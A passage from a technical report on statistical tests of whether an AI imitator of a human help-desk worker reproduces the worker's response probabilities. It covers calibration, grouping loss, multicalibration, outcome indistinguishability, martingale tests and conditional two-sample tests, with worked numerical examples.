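Suppose each context contains a coin, and the response is the result of tossing it. Half of the coins land heads 90% of the time, and the other half land heads 10% of the time. A model gives heads a probability of 50% in every context. Heads come up in half of all contexts, so the model is perfectly calibrated, yet its probability is off by 40 percentage points in every context. The faulty refund imitator from the previous section has the same defect, since it always predicts 20%, which is the worker's overall refund rate.

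This error is called grouping loss, and it comes from contexts that receive the same prediction but have different true probabilities. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a known decomposition of prediction scores to separate it from miscalibration. Let q be the prediction, p the true probability, and c the average true probability among contexts with the same prediction. Then the expected squared error is

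E[(q − c)²] + E[(c − p)²] + E[p(1 − p)].

The three terms are the calibration loss, the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which comes from randomness in the responses. For the coins they are 0, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.25. If every coin were fair, the terms would be 0, 0 and 0.25, with the same total. So we can't tell from a squared error of 0.25 whether the responses are unpredictable or the model has missed a pattern.

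A model can be calibrated and make the best yes-or-no guess in every context but still give the wrong probabilities. For example, if the true probability is 55% in half of the contexts and 85% in the other half, a model that predicts 70% for all of them is calibrated, and "yes" is always the best guess, but each prediction is off by 15 percentage points.

With one response per context, a tester can detect part of the grouping loss by splitting the contexts that share a prediction. Suppose a visible mark identifies the kind of coin correctly 75% of the time. Heads then come up in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the contexts marked as heads-biased and in 30% of the others. Both frequencies are 20 percentage points from the prediction of 50%, which accounts for 0.2² = 0.04 of the grouping loss of 0.16. The remaining 0.12 comes from differences within each half, which a tester cannot detect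 with this split.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues use this idea to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They use part of the data to choose the split and the rest to measure the frequencies, then subtract the differences that chance alone would produce. A high estimate is a reason to reject a model, but a low one may only mean that the split missed the relevant feature.

They tested 15 image classifiers on paintings, toys, origami and other renditions of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, even after a correction that calibrated them. They had little or none on the standard test images. A language model trained to match questions to five topics showed signs of grouping loss on five new topics, but not on the original ones. In these experiments, grouping loss was mainly a problem on unfamiliar inputs.

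The coin example also shows a weakness of the ECE. If the model changes its prediction to 50.1% for the heads-biased coins and 49.9% for the others, each prediction moves by at most 0.1 percentage points, but the ECE jumps from zero to about 0.4. Putting all predictions from 49% to 51% in one bin would bring it back to zero. Gopalan and Hu want a measure that does not change so abruptly, and they discuss several alternatives. In *measuring multi calibration*, Okati, Haimovich and colleagues avoid bins by building on the Kuiper statistic, which sorts cases by prediction, keeps a running total of the gaps between outcomes and predictions, and takes the range of that total.

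### Calibration within overlapping groups

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced a stricter requirement called multicalibration. The tester lists groups of contexts, which may overlap, and the predictor has to be calibrated within each one. Concern about unfair predictions motivated this requirement. For example, a bank that gives everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated for that district, but it underrates the residents who would repay.

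If one group contains only the heads-biased coins, the model fails there because it predicts a 50% chance of heads, but heads come up 90% of the time. It also fails on the group with the heads mark, where heads come up 70% of the time. But a model that predicts 70% for contexts with the heads mark and 30% for the others passes the check on both groups, even though its predictions are off by 20 points in three quarters of the contexts and by 60 points in the rest.

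Checking one attribute at a time can miss a pattern. Suppose the worker approves requests from new customers in the morning and from returning customers in the afternoon, refuses all others, and receives all four kinds equally often. The approval rate is 50% for new customers, for returning customers, in the morning and in the afternoon. An imitator that always predicts 50% passes on all four groups but fails on new customers in the morning. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore suggest defining groups by a family of simple computations, such as all combinations of four attributes. With 50 yes-or-no attributes, this gives about 3.7 million groups.

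A failed check also shows how to repair the predictor. A multicalibration algorithm finds a group and a predicted value that differs greatly from the observed frequency, moves those predictions towards that frequency, and repeats. Each correction brings the predictions closer to the true probabilities on average, so the process ends after a limited number of steps. The algorithm can provably make any predictor multicalibrated without reducing its accuracy.

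### Outcome indistinguishability

A group with a predicted value is one kind of check. Dwork and colleagues allow any procedure, called a distinguisher, that examines a context and an outcome and then accepts or rejects. In this report's notation, an imitator satisfies outcome indistinguishability for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if every D in the class satisfies

| Pr[D(x, y) accepts] − Pr[D(x, y′) accepts] | ≤ ε,

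where x is a random context, y is the human response and y′ is a response drawn from the imitator. At the refund desk, let D accept if the customer reports a fault and receives a refund. It accepts 20% of human pairs and 4% of imitated ones, so the imitator fails for any ε below 0.16.

The auditors' levels of access, introduced in the first section, give four versions of this definition:

| Level | What the distinguisher receives besides the context and outcome | How strong the requirement is |
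|---|---|---|
| No access | Nothing | Equivalent to correct average probabilities in a related set of groups |
| Sample access | The prediction for that context | Equivalent to multicalibration on a related set of groups |
| Oracle access | Predictions for any other contexts it queries | Stronger than sample access |
| Code access | The predictor's code | Can reproduce all the checks above |

Oracle access adds power only when the queries depend on the sampled case. If a distinguisher makes all its queries before seeing the case and keeps only a b-bit summary of the answers, 2ᵇ distinguishers with sample access (1,024 for ten bits) can replace it, each with one possible summary built in. A distinguisher that queries after seeing the case can use the predictor's answers to easier questions to check its answer to a harder one that the distinguisher could not have answered alone. Dwork and colleagues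 prove, under a common assumption about how hard it is to count certain patterns in networks, that in some situations any predictor that passes such checks must be far more complex than the distinguishers.

Their work concentrates on yes-or-no outcomes. For text, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a related guarantee about recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. If training minimises the average error in predicting the next token, no distinguisher of limited size can reliably tell the next k tokens of a real document from the network's continuation. This is because any successful distinguisher could be used to improve the network, by making the continuations it flags less likely. If the distinguisher's advantage is α, this change reduces the prediction loss by at least α²/4k per token.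 So if a slightly larger network lowers the loss by less than ε²/4k, no distinguisher of that size has an advantage above ε.

For k = 20 and ε = 0.01, that threshold is 1.25 millionths per token. The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss for each network size, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The advantage is averaged over the openings of real documents, so a large error after a rare opening could go unnoticed.

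### How the number of responses grows with the checks

*Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) gives the closest result for checking an imitator that already exists. It considers groups that make up at least a fraction γ of contexts, and bins that hold at least a fraction ψ of a group's predictions. To estimate every calibration error to within ε, the tester needs a number of responses proportional to 1/(ε²γψ), multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups. The paper also proves that the dependence on ε, γ and ψ cannot be improved.

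Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, can be used to estimate how many responses are needed. Suppose there are 10,000 combinations of group and bin. With about 2,600 independent responses in each, all the observed frequencies will be within five percentage points of the true averages with 95% probability. With 10 million combinations, each needs about 4,000 responses. If the rarest combination covers 1% of contexts, the totals are about 260,000 and 400,000 conversations, since each conversation counts towards many groups. If it covers one context in 100,000, both totals are a thousand times larger. The number of conversations needed therefore grows slowly as groups are added, unless the new groups are rare. Bins for rare actions also need much finer precision than five points.

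Building a multicalibrated predictor takes more data than plain calibration. Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* that the number of responses needed to reach error ε grows roughly as ε⁻³ rather than ε⁻². Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many responses instead of four. The ε⁻³ rate holds even if the number of groups grows quite slowly as ε shrinks. If the number of groups is fixed, the rate is ε⁻², because the groups divide the contexts into a fixed number of cells and the learner can predict the observed frequency in each.

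An earlier bound on the sample size needed to learn a predictor that satisfies outcome indistinguishability at the no-access level grows with the logarithm of the number of distinguishers. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) replaces this logarithm with the fat-shattering dimension and proves a matching lower bound. This dimension is roughly the largest number of contexts that the class of distinguishers can divide into high and low scores in every possible way, with a clear gap between them. If the class contains every distinguisher and there are infinitely many contexts, the dimension is infinite and no finite sample is enough. This agrees with the coin-flip argument, because passing every distinguisher means that the imitator's average error is at most ε.

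Hu and colleagues see the choice of distinguishers as an advantage when data are scarce. For example, a detector for self-driving cars might be wrong on 1% of images, all of them showing serious obstructions. A tester who cannot get the error much lower across all images can still check the images of serious obstructions separately.

Even with a few fixed groups, some questions cannot be answered with any finite sample. In *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*, Derhake, Devic and colleagues construct a case where no finite sample shows whether the distance from a predictor to the nearest perfectly multicalibrated one is zero or more than 0.2. An arbitrarily small change in one true probability can eliminate the nearby multicalibrated predictor. The calibration error within each group does not have this problem, so it is safer to test.

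### Predictions that observation cannot refute

Dwork and colleagues accept that a predictor can pass every feasible check and still be far from the true probabilities. They argue that demanding more than passing these checks is futile, because if no efficient procedure can tell the predictor's outcomes from real ones, even a sceptic with the complete code and all the records has no evidence against it. They compare such a predictor to a scientific hypothesis that has survived every feasible attempt to falsify it.

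Whether an imitator passes depends on the information in the record. If the help desk starts recording the time of day, an imitator that used to pass may fail. Dwork and colleagues show that the developer can then update the predictor and test it again. Each update that fixes a substantial failure brings the predictor substantially closer to the true probabilities, so the number of such updates is limited.

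A quantilizer creates a further difficulty because the checks cover only the contexts and groups the tester has chosen. As Derhake and colleagues point out, multicalibration places no requirement on contexts outside the groups, and no sample of manageable size will reveal an error in a group that almost never occurs. One of their measures therefore weights each group's error by its share of contexts. If the imitator is wrong by 50 percentage points in a group that makes up one in 10,000 conversations, that group's weighted error is only 0.00005.

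A quantilizer can make such conversations common. Suppose a certain opening reply leads to an argument about compensation. The worker and the imitator each give it once in 10,000 conversations, but the value estimate favours it. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer can give it once in 100 conversations. The imitator then has to predict how the worker handles these arguments, but a million human conversations contain only about a hundred of them. Experiments by Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that grouping loss is more likely in unfamiliar contexts like these.

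A tester can check the imitator specifically on the replies that the quantilizer would keep. In each recorded context, let A be the set of these replies, the top 1% by estimated value. The imitator gives A a probability of about 1% by construction. If the imitator is faithful, about 10,000 human replies in a million independent conversations will fall into A, give or take 200. If only 2,000 do, the imitator gives the selected replies five times too much probability on average, which is strong evidence against using it as a base. Passing the check would be weaker evidence in its favour, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, as with the coins, and because the recorded contexts do not include the new ones that the quantilizer's replies would create.

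### Testing turns that depend on one another

The sample sizes above assume independent responses, but turns in a conversation depend on one another. The tester in the previous section could therefore use only one turn from each conversation, whereas calibration checks can use every turn.

Let pₜ be the imitator's probability of an action in A at turn t, calculated from the context before the response. Let yₜ be one if the person takes such an action and zero otherwise. The tester adds up the differences:

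M = (y₁ − p₁) + (y₂ − p₂) + … + (y_T − p_T).

Suppose the context at each turn contains everything from the past that helps to predict the response. If the imitator is right, then:

1. Given everything that has happened before turn t, the expected value of yₜ is pₜ, so the expected value of the next difference is zero.
2. The expected value of the sum after the next turn is therefore its present value, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is called a martingale.
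3. Two differences from different turns are uncorrelated, because the later one has mean zero whatever the earlier one was. The variance of M is therefore the expected total of pₜ(1 − pₜ), just as for independent responses with the same probabilities.

Suppose the imitator gives an action a probability of 2% in each of 10,000 turns. It predicts 200 occurrences, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. If the person takes the action 250 times, the gap is about 3.6 standard deviations, which is strong evidence against the imitator. When the probabilities vary between turns, a version of Hoeffding's inequality for martingales gives a more cautious rule. The probability that M is ever at least c away from zero in the first T turns is at most 2·exp(−2c²/T). With T = 10,000, an alarm at c = 136 keeps the false-alarm rate below 5%, even if the tester checks after every turn.

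The test also works group by group. The tester sums only the differences from turns in the group, and the sum is still a martingale as long as membership depends only on what came before the response. The group could be turns after a fault report, for example, but not replies that ended the conversation, because the reply itself determines membership.

In the previous section, redrawing the worker's "Hello" or "Hi" broke the link between that reply and the next context. The martingale test keeps that link because it leaves the record unchanged. A tester could use every push in Carey's Mountain Car rounds, or even a single history that never restarts.

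A predictor designed for a known test may pass it without matching the true probabilities. Dwork and colleagues describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about forecasters who see each outcome before making the next prediction. For any test that the true probabilities would pass with high probability, some forecasting method passes just as reliably, even if the forecaster doesn't know how the outcomes arise. This gives testers a reason to keep some checks hidden from the developer.

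### Habits that the context leaves out

The first step of the martingale argument fails if the past helps to predict the response but is missing from the context. Suppose the worker is generous on a random half of days and strict on the others. The worker gives refunds in 30% of conversations on generous days and 10% on strict days. If each context contains only the current conversation and no sign of the worker's mood, the correct probability of a refund is 20%. An imitator that gives this probability is faithful, but after several refunds in one morning, the probability of another is higher than 20%.

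With 50 one-reply conversations a day for 100 days, the martingale calculation gives M a standard deviation of about 28. The true standard deviation is about 57, because the 50 differences from one day tend to have the same sign. A test that rejects when M is more than 1.96 × 28 from zero would therefore reject the faithful imitator about a third of the time, instead of 5%.

If moods on different days are independent, the tester can add up the differences for each day and estimate the variation from the 100 daily totals. This approximately restores the false-alarm rate, but it reduces the 5,000 conversations to 100 independent units. Similarly, if an imitator represents many workers who each have their own lasting habits, each worker is one unit, however many conversations they contribute.

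Alternatively, the developer can add the worker's earlier conversations to the context. A faithful imitator would then start each day near 20% and move towards 30% or 10% as the worker's decisions accumulate. The martingale argument holds again if those conversations contain everything from the past that helps to predict the next response. But this changes what the imitator has to match, so an imitator that still gives 20% in every conversation is no longer faithful, although it was under the old definition of the context.

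## The case for smoothness: borrowing evidence from similar contexts

Conversations rarely repeat, but many are nearly the same. One customer writes that the kettle arrived broken, and another writes that the kettle was broken on arrival. If the worker treats the two messages alike, the replies are almost two draws from the same distribution, so a tester can use one in place of a repeat of the other. The smoothness assumption is that a person's response probabilities are similar in similar contexts.

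A calibration check averages over a group of contexts, so it can miss errors in individual ones. If behavior is smooth, meaning that it varies little between similar contexts, an average over similar contexts is also informative about each of them. In Carey's Mountain Car, a tester could divide position and velocity into 20 ranges each, giving 400 cells. If the player's probability of pushing left varies by at most 10 percentage points within a cell, then the frequency observed over 100 pushes there will usually be within 20 points of the probability everywhere in the cell, allowing 10 points for chance and 10 for the variation. So 40,000 pushes spread evenly across the cells would reveal most errors well above 20 points.

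### Two sources with different contexts

A conditional two-sample test checks whether two sources have the same response distribution given the context, even if they responded to different contexts. For example, an outside auditor might have logs from both the worker and the deployed imitator but no way to run the imitator.

Lee, Cha and Kim prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that such a test needs an assumption. If the contexts are continuous and a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every pair of sources that respond alike, then its power is also at most α against every pair that responds differently. This holds even if the contexts are restricted to a bounded range. The coin-flip argument concerned hidden rules, but this theorem also covers obvious differences, such as a worker who gives refunds 99% of the time and an imitator that gives them 1% of the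 time.

The proof builds on Shah and Peters, whose main idea is to hide one variable in the distant digits of another. Here is a sketch for a context that is a number between 0 and 1 and a response that is either a refund or no refund:

1. Take two sources that respond differently, and suppose that a test detects this with probability above α.
2. Cut off each context after 30 decimal places and write the response in the 31st place, with 1 for a refund and 0 for no refund.
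3. Both altered sources now follow the same rule, which is to give a refund exactly when the 31st digit is 1. They differ only in how often that digit is 1, which is a difference in their contexts.
4. No context has moved by more than 10⁻³⁰, so the test behaves almost exactly as before and still raises an alarm with probability above α.
5. The altered sources respond alike, so these are false alarms, and the test breaks its own limit.

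This version of the proof doesn't cover a test that happens to read the 31st digit. The full proof therefore considers many hiding places and shows that at least one works. It also adds a little noise to keep the altered contexts continuous.

### When the imitator answers the person's contexts

The third step fails if the tester runs the imitator on the same contexts that the worker answered. The 31st digit is then the same for both, so it cannot explain a difference between their responses. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, point out that with shared contexts the problem reduces to an ordinary comparison of pairs. Valid tests with power against any fixed error then exist, and they limit false alarms without assuming smoothness.

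Smoothness still matters for power. Shah and Peters recall an older result about problems with no such restriction. If the alternatives include everything beyond a small fixed distance from the null hypothesis, no test has worst-case power that tends to one as the sample grows. For every sample size, some large difference remains hard to detect. Suppose the worker's decision depends on the thirtieth decimal place of the context, as in an example from *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*. Because this rule is fixed, a test that compares ever closer neighbours will eventually detect it, but only once the neighbours agree to about thirty decimal places, which would take around 10³⁰ contexts.

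Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, developed a test for shared contexts. Each context i has a human response yᵢ and an imitated response zᵢ. With a kernel ℓ that scores the similarity of two responses, the test calculates, for each context i and each of its nearest neighbours j,

H(i,j) = ℓ(yᵢ,yⱼ) + ℓ(zᵢ,zⱼ) − ℓ(yᵢ,zⱼ) − ℓ(zᵢ,yⱼ),

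and averages the results. If the imitator is faithful, yᵢ and zᵢ have the same distribution, so the four terms cancel on average even when j is nothing like i. Bad neighbours therefore cause no extra false alarms.

They do reduce power. Suppose the worker gives a refund exactly when the customer reports a fault, while the imitator gives one with 20% probability in every conversation. Let ℓ be one for identical decisions and zero otherwise. If neighbours always match on whether a fault was reported, H averages 1.28 among fault reports and 0.08 elsewhere, or 0.32 overall. If the similarity measure does not account for faults, H averages zero and the test cannot detect the error.

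The simplest version of the test compares the average with a normal distribution, which is accurate only in large samples. When the tester can sample from the imitator, another version controls false alarms exactly at any sample size. In every context, the tester draws one reference response and M further responses from the imitator, which form M imitated sets across the contexts. The tester compares the reference responses with the human ones, then with each imitated set. The p-value is the share of these M + 1 comparisons whose statistic is at least as far from zero as the human comparison's. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that at the 5% level, 20 imitated sets are enough for the power to approach one against any fixed error as the number of contexts grows. The test uses every human response, but it requires the records to be independent and each context to be a list of numbers of the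 same fixed length.

In one application, which resembles the imitation problem, Chatterjee and colleagues used the test to compare a fast model with a simulation of galaxy redshifts. Astronomers use fast models in place of slow simulators, and the test can check whether a fast model gives the right distribution for each input.

### What a test must estimate when the contexts differ

An auditor with only two sets of logs has to correct for the difference in contexts, and every method for this relies on an estimate. One approach turns the problem into a test of conditional independence. The auditor puts all records in one list and labels each with its source. The sources respond alike exactly when the label gives no further information about the response once the context is known. Lee, Cha and Kim show how to use any conditional independence test for this purpose. Most such tests assume that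 the number of records from each source is random, whereas the auditor's numbers are fixed, so their procedure randomly chooses how many records to keep from each source and discards the rest. With 1,000 records from each source and the setting used in their experiments, this discards about 5% of the data.

Shah and Peters proposed one such test, the generalised covariance measure. It predicts both the response and the label from the context, then multiplies the two prediction errors for each record. If the sources respond alike, the products average about zero. For the false-alarm rate to approach its target, the product of the two mean squared errors has to shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of records. It is enough for both typical errors to shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 records and 0.05 for 160,000. This is easier when the response and label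 are predictable from the context, and smoothness is one reason they may be.

The generalised covariance measure would not detect the faulty refund imitator. With equal numbers of human and imitated records from the same kinds of conversation, the products average +0.2 among fault reports and −0.05 among the others. Fault reports make up 20% of conversations, so the overall average is 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0. Giving the fault reports a weight of +1 and the others −1 would raise it to 0.08. A weighted version of the test exists, but the tester has to find weights that separate the relevant contexts.

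Another approach reweights one set of records. If 20% of the worker's conversations and 40% of the imitator's include a fault report, the auditor gives the imitator's fault reports a weight of ½ and its other conversations a weight of 4/3. The two sets then have the same mix of contexts, and the auditor can use a classifier or a kernel test, as with shared contexts. In general, the weight is a density ratio, which is a context's frequency among the worker's records divided by its frequency among the imitator's. A context that is a thousand times as common in the worker's records gets a weight of 1,000, so a few records can determine the result.

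Lee, Cha and Kim used 80% of their records to estimate the density ratio and 20% for the test. In one simulation with 10 features, their kernel test detected a shift in every trial at the largest sample size when the ratio was bounded, but in only 9.4% of trials when it was not. They also compared samples of superconductors described by 81 features. Several tests produced too many false alarms when a simple linear model estimated the ratio, and a more flexible model reduced the false alarms considerably.

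A third approach avoids weights by training a generative model on each source. Gao, Huang and colleagues use each model to generate responses to the other source's contexts, compare each generated response with the real one, and multiply the comparisons from the two directions. This cancels the main effect of the models' errors when the sources respond alike, so each model's error only has to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The problem for an auditor is that a generative model of the worker is another imitator. To use it to judge the first imitator, the auditor has to believe that its error is already small at the available sample size, which a convergence rate does not show.

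*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions*, by Zhu and Zhao, extends the comparison of prediction errors using flow matching, a way to train generative models that gradually turn random noise into a response. At each moment, a learned function gives the velocity at which the unfinished response should move in a given context. Under suitable conditions, two sources respond alike exactly when their velocity functions agree. Zhu and Zhao estimate one velocity function for the combined data and the probability that a record comes from each source, then multiply the two prediction errors. These products can be positive in some contexts and negative in others, and would then cancel in a plain average, so the test uses a kernel to detect them. The product of the two estimation errors has to shrink faster than n^(−1/2). The responses must be lists of numbers, so an auditor of dialogue would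 have to convert both the replies and the contexts to numbers.

### A simulation with 100 features

Zhu and Zhao compared their test with two versions of the generator test and with a density-ratio test by Xiaoyu Hu and Jing Lei. Each source supplied 2,000 records, each with 100 features and one numeric response. The features had different averages in the two sources. In one problem, the second source's responses were shifted up or down relative to the first source's. In the other, they had the same average but a wider spread. The table gives the percentage of 500 trials in which each test raised an alarm at the 5% level.

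| True difference in responses | Flow matching | Generators (diffusion) | Generators (mixture) | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift problem: none | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Shift of 0.2 standard deviations of the noise | 62.4 | 3.2 | 5.4 | 32.2 |
| Shift of 0.5 standard deviations | 100 | 16.2 | 38.2 | 94.0 |
| Spread problem: none | 6.4 | 6.8 | 3.4 | 47.4 |
| Noise twice as large | 58.4 | 50.8 | 26.8 | 48.0 |

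The flow-matching test did best here, but the diffusion version of the generator test did better when the response consisted of three numbers and the noise doubled. In that case, the diffusion version flagged a mismatch in every trial, compared with 56.6% of trials for the flow-matching test.

In the spread problem, the density-ratio test reported a difference about equally often whether or not one existed, so its results were almost uninformative. This was probably because few contexts were common in both sources, which made the weights extreme. Each of the 100 features differed by only 0.4 standard deviations between the sources, but together they put the sources four standard deviations apart. The simulation also favoured methods that assume smoothness, because the average response was a linear function of the features. A rule that reversed between neighbouring contexts would be a much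 harder test for all four methods.

### Finding the region where two sources differ

Each of these tests gives one answer for the whole population of contexts. Massiani, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Conditional Two-Sample Test*, instead return a region, the set of contexts in which the data show a difference. At the help desk, this could tell the developer that the imitator's deletion probability is wrong for customers who forgot their passwords. To test deletion, the method would work as follows:

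1. Code each response as one if it deletes the account and zero otherwise. The average response in a context is then the probability of deletion.
2. Estimate this average for each source with kernel ridge regression, which fits a function to the responses and penalises abrupt changes. A response counts most towards the estimate in contexts similar to its own.
3. Calculate a margin B(x) for each source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average must lie within B(x) of the estimate in every context at once.
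4. Reject equality in context x if the two estimates differ by more than B₁(x) + B₂(x).

If the true averages are equal in some context and both margins hold, the estimates there differ by at most the sum of the margins. A false rejection anywhere therefore requires at least one set of margins to fail, which has probability at most δ₁ + δ₂. If both are set to 2.5%, the tester can trust the whole region at the 5% level without correcting further for examining many contexts.

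Suppose the estimated deletion probability after a forgotten password is 0.02 for the worker, with a margin of 0.05, and 0.30 for the imitator, with a margin of 0.03. The gap of 0.28 exceeds the combined margin of 0.08, so these contexts belong to the region. If the worker had answered so few similar messages that the worker's margin were 0.4, the same gap would not be enough. A tester who can calculate the imitator's probabilities exactly needs a margin only for the worker.

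For a single number as the response, the margin is

B(x) = [S + (ρ/√λ) · √(2 ln(√det(I + K/λ)/δ))] · s(x).

K is the table of similarities between the recorded contexts, I is the identity matrix, λ is the strength of the penalty and ρ bounds the noise in the responses. The factor s(x) measures the lack of evidence near x. If the kernel k gives identical contexts a similarity of one, s(x) is close to zero when many recorded contexts are similar to x and close to one when none are.

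S is the prior bound on smoothness, and the tester has to supply it. Technically, it limits the norm of the true average-response function in the space of functions that the kernel defines. In practical terms, it limits how much the average response p can change between two contexts:

| p(x) − p(x′) | ≤ S · √(2 − 2k(x,x′)).

If two contexts have a similarity of 0.98, the square root is 0.2. With S = 1, the probability of deletion can differ by at most 20 percentage points between them. With S = 5, it can differ by 100 points, so the bound rules nothing out.

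The margin reflects this. A tester might have a million responses to one context x′ and none to any other, and want to know the probability in a context x whose similarity to x′ is 0.98. However small the noise becomes, s(x) stays above 0.19, so the margin is at least about 0.2 times S. With S = 1, the tester can detect a large error in x. With S = 5, the margin covers nearly the whole range of probabilities, so the million responses are almost useless for detecting such an error.

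Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that S cannot be known in practice and that the theoretical margins are too cautious, so they estimate margins by resampling the data. In an example with 25 measurements from each source, the resampled margins were much narrower and the test found more of the difference. However, the resampled margins have no guarantee. When S is known, the guarantee also holds if earlier responses influence later contexts, so the tester can use every turn of a conversation, under the same condition as in the martingale test.

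In another experiment, two sources differed only in one part of a two-dimensional space of contexts. When few records came from that part, the local test detected the difference more often than Hu and Lei's test, even though the latter was given the true densities. A local test can detect a rare error where it occurs, before a single statistic for all contexts dilutes it. But Massiani and colleagues drew the functions in their experiments from the same smooth class that their theory assumes, so the results show the method's value when that assumption holds.

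### Why these tests fail in practice

In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (NeurIPS 2025), Zheng He and colleagues trace the failures of these tests to ordinary prediction errors, whereas the proof with hidden digits suggests that tests fail because someone could construct a strange distribution. They study kernel tests that, like the generalised covariance measure, compare what remains of two variables after predicting both from the context. If the tester knew the correct predictions, a valid test with power against any fixed difference would exist, whatever the distribution, so the difficulty comes from having to estimate them.

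Suppose a model slightly underestimates both variables in the same contexts. Both residuals are then higher in those contexts, which the test counts as evidence of a relationship. More test data can make this problem worse, because the usual threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/n while the contribution of a fixed prediction error stays the same. With enough data, the test will almost certainly indicate a relationship even when none exists.

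The choice of similarity measure can also hide a real difference. In one example, the context C is a single number from a standard normal distribution, and two variables have a correlation of sin(βC), which is positive in some contexts, negative in others, and zero on average. The length scale of the context kernel sets how far apart two contexts can be and still count as similar. If it is too long, the positive and negative correlations cancel, while a very short one leaves hardly any records to compare. With β = 2, the signal from He and colleagues' formula is less than 1% as large at a length scale of 10 as at 0.5.

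Researchers often reuse the kernel that worked best for predicting the variables, which He and colleagues show can be a poor choice. For example, slow trends in a machine's vibration might predict how each of two parts behaves, while only a fast resonance connects the parts. At a help desk, the topic of a message might predict most of the worker's replies, while the imitator's mistakes depend on a negation or a date in it.

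One proposal is to choose the kernel on separate data to maximise the test's estimated power. This finds better length scales, but it can also select the scale at which the prediction errors look most like a real relationship. With 200 training records, the false-alarm rate rose sharply at some length scales, but it stayed under control with 1,000. In an experiment with several features, the test raised false alarms 21% of the time when the predictions and the possible relationship depended on the same feature, and 10% when they depended on different ones.

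This gives developers a strong reason to run the imitator on the contexts that the person answered. Shuffling or redrawing responses then controls the rate of false alarms, so the tester can try many similarity measures on one part of the data and use the best one on the remainder.

### When one word reverses the reply

Smoothness is harder to assume for dialogue than for vibration or redshift. "Please close my account" and "Please don't close my account" differ by one word, but a competent worker closes the account only after the first. Whether this violates the assumption depends on how similarity is measured. Measures for text usually use an embedding, a list of numbers that a model calculates from a passage so that related passages get similar lists. An embedding that mainly records the topic would put the two requests close together. If their similarity were 0.98, the worker's behaviour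 would require S to be at least 5. With S that large, one request would give Massiani and colleagues' test almost no evidence about the other.

The nearest-neighbour test would fail differently. Suppose half of the customers make each request and the imitator deletes the account half of the time in both cases. If the embedding separates the requests, H averages 0.5 and the error is easy to find. If every context has equal numbers of both kinds among its neighbours, H averages zero and the test misses the error. An embedding taken from the imitator itself is especially risky, because an imitator that makes this error by ignoring the word "don't" may well also give the two requests nearly the same embedding.

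A tester can add features by hand, such as whether the customer asked for the account to be closed. This works for distinctions someone has thought of, as with the groups in a calibration check. A much more detailed embedding brings back the problem Jin and colleagues found with many features, because close neighbours become rare. Suppose a million contexts are spread evenly, and the tester chooses equally wide ranges, one per feature, so that on average one context falls within all of them. With two features, each range covers a thousandth of the possible values. With 20 features it covers half, and with 300 about 95%. Real conversations vary in far fewer independent ways than an embedding has numbers, so the true figures are less extreme. Still, Gao, Huang and colleagues warn that tests based on local neighbourhoods may lose both power and reliable false-alarm rates when the contexts are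 learned features of this kind.

The tester also has little way to check the smoothness assumption with only one response per context. If two customers send nearly the same message and only one gets a refund, the worker may have decided at random, or the small difference in wording may have mattered. A tester who assumes smoothness treats the disagreement as chance. If the wording did matter, an imitator that gives each customer a refund with probability one half is wrong about both, and the test will accept it.

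## The case for repetition: collecting two or more responses per context

Suppose again that two customers send nearly the same message and only one gets a refund. A tester can learn whether the wording mattered by collecting a second, independent reply to every such message. The two replies to a message will always agree if the wording determines the decision, but will disagree about half the time if the worker chooses at random with equal odds.

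The same approach works for the hidden rule from the first section, where the imitator gives yes and no a probability of one half each. Two answers in each of ten contexts can expose the error even if the tester doesn't know the rule, while single answers in a billion contexts could not. A person with a fixed rule gives the same answer twice in all ten contexts. If the imitator were faithful, the probability of this would be only 1/1,024.

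Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. For every X-ray in some group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. The X-rays may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly call for a cast while the other half clearly don't. With one doctor's opinion per X-ray, the opinions split evenly in both cases. With two independent opinions per X-ray, the doctors disagree on half of the ambiguous X-rays but on none of the clear ones.

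All the methods below assume that the responses to a context are independent draws from one distribution, which may not be true of people.

### Estimating the distance in one context

Let the imitator's error in context x be the squared distance between the two distributions:

d²(x) = Σ (P(y|x) − Q(y|x))² = Σ P(y|x)² − 2 Σ P(y|x)Q(y|x) + Σ Q(y|x)²,

where each sum runs over all responses y. Two human responses y₁ and y₂ are enough to estimate all three terms:

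1. Σ P(y|x)² is the probability that two independent human responses are the same. The indicator 1[y₁ = y₂], which is one if they match and zero otherwise, has exactly this average.
2. Σ P(y|x)Q(y|x) is the average probability that the imitator gives to a human response. Q(y₁|x) and Q(y₂|x) each have this average, so their sum estimates twice the term.
3. Σ Q(y|x)² depends only on the imitator, so the tester can calculate it or estimate it from samples.

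The estimate is therefore

1[y₁ = y₂] − Q(y₁|x) − Q(y₂|x) + Σ Q(y|x)².

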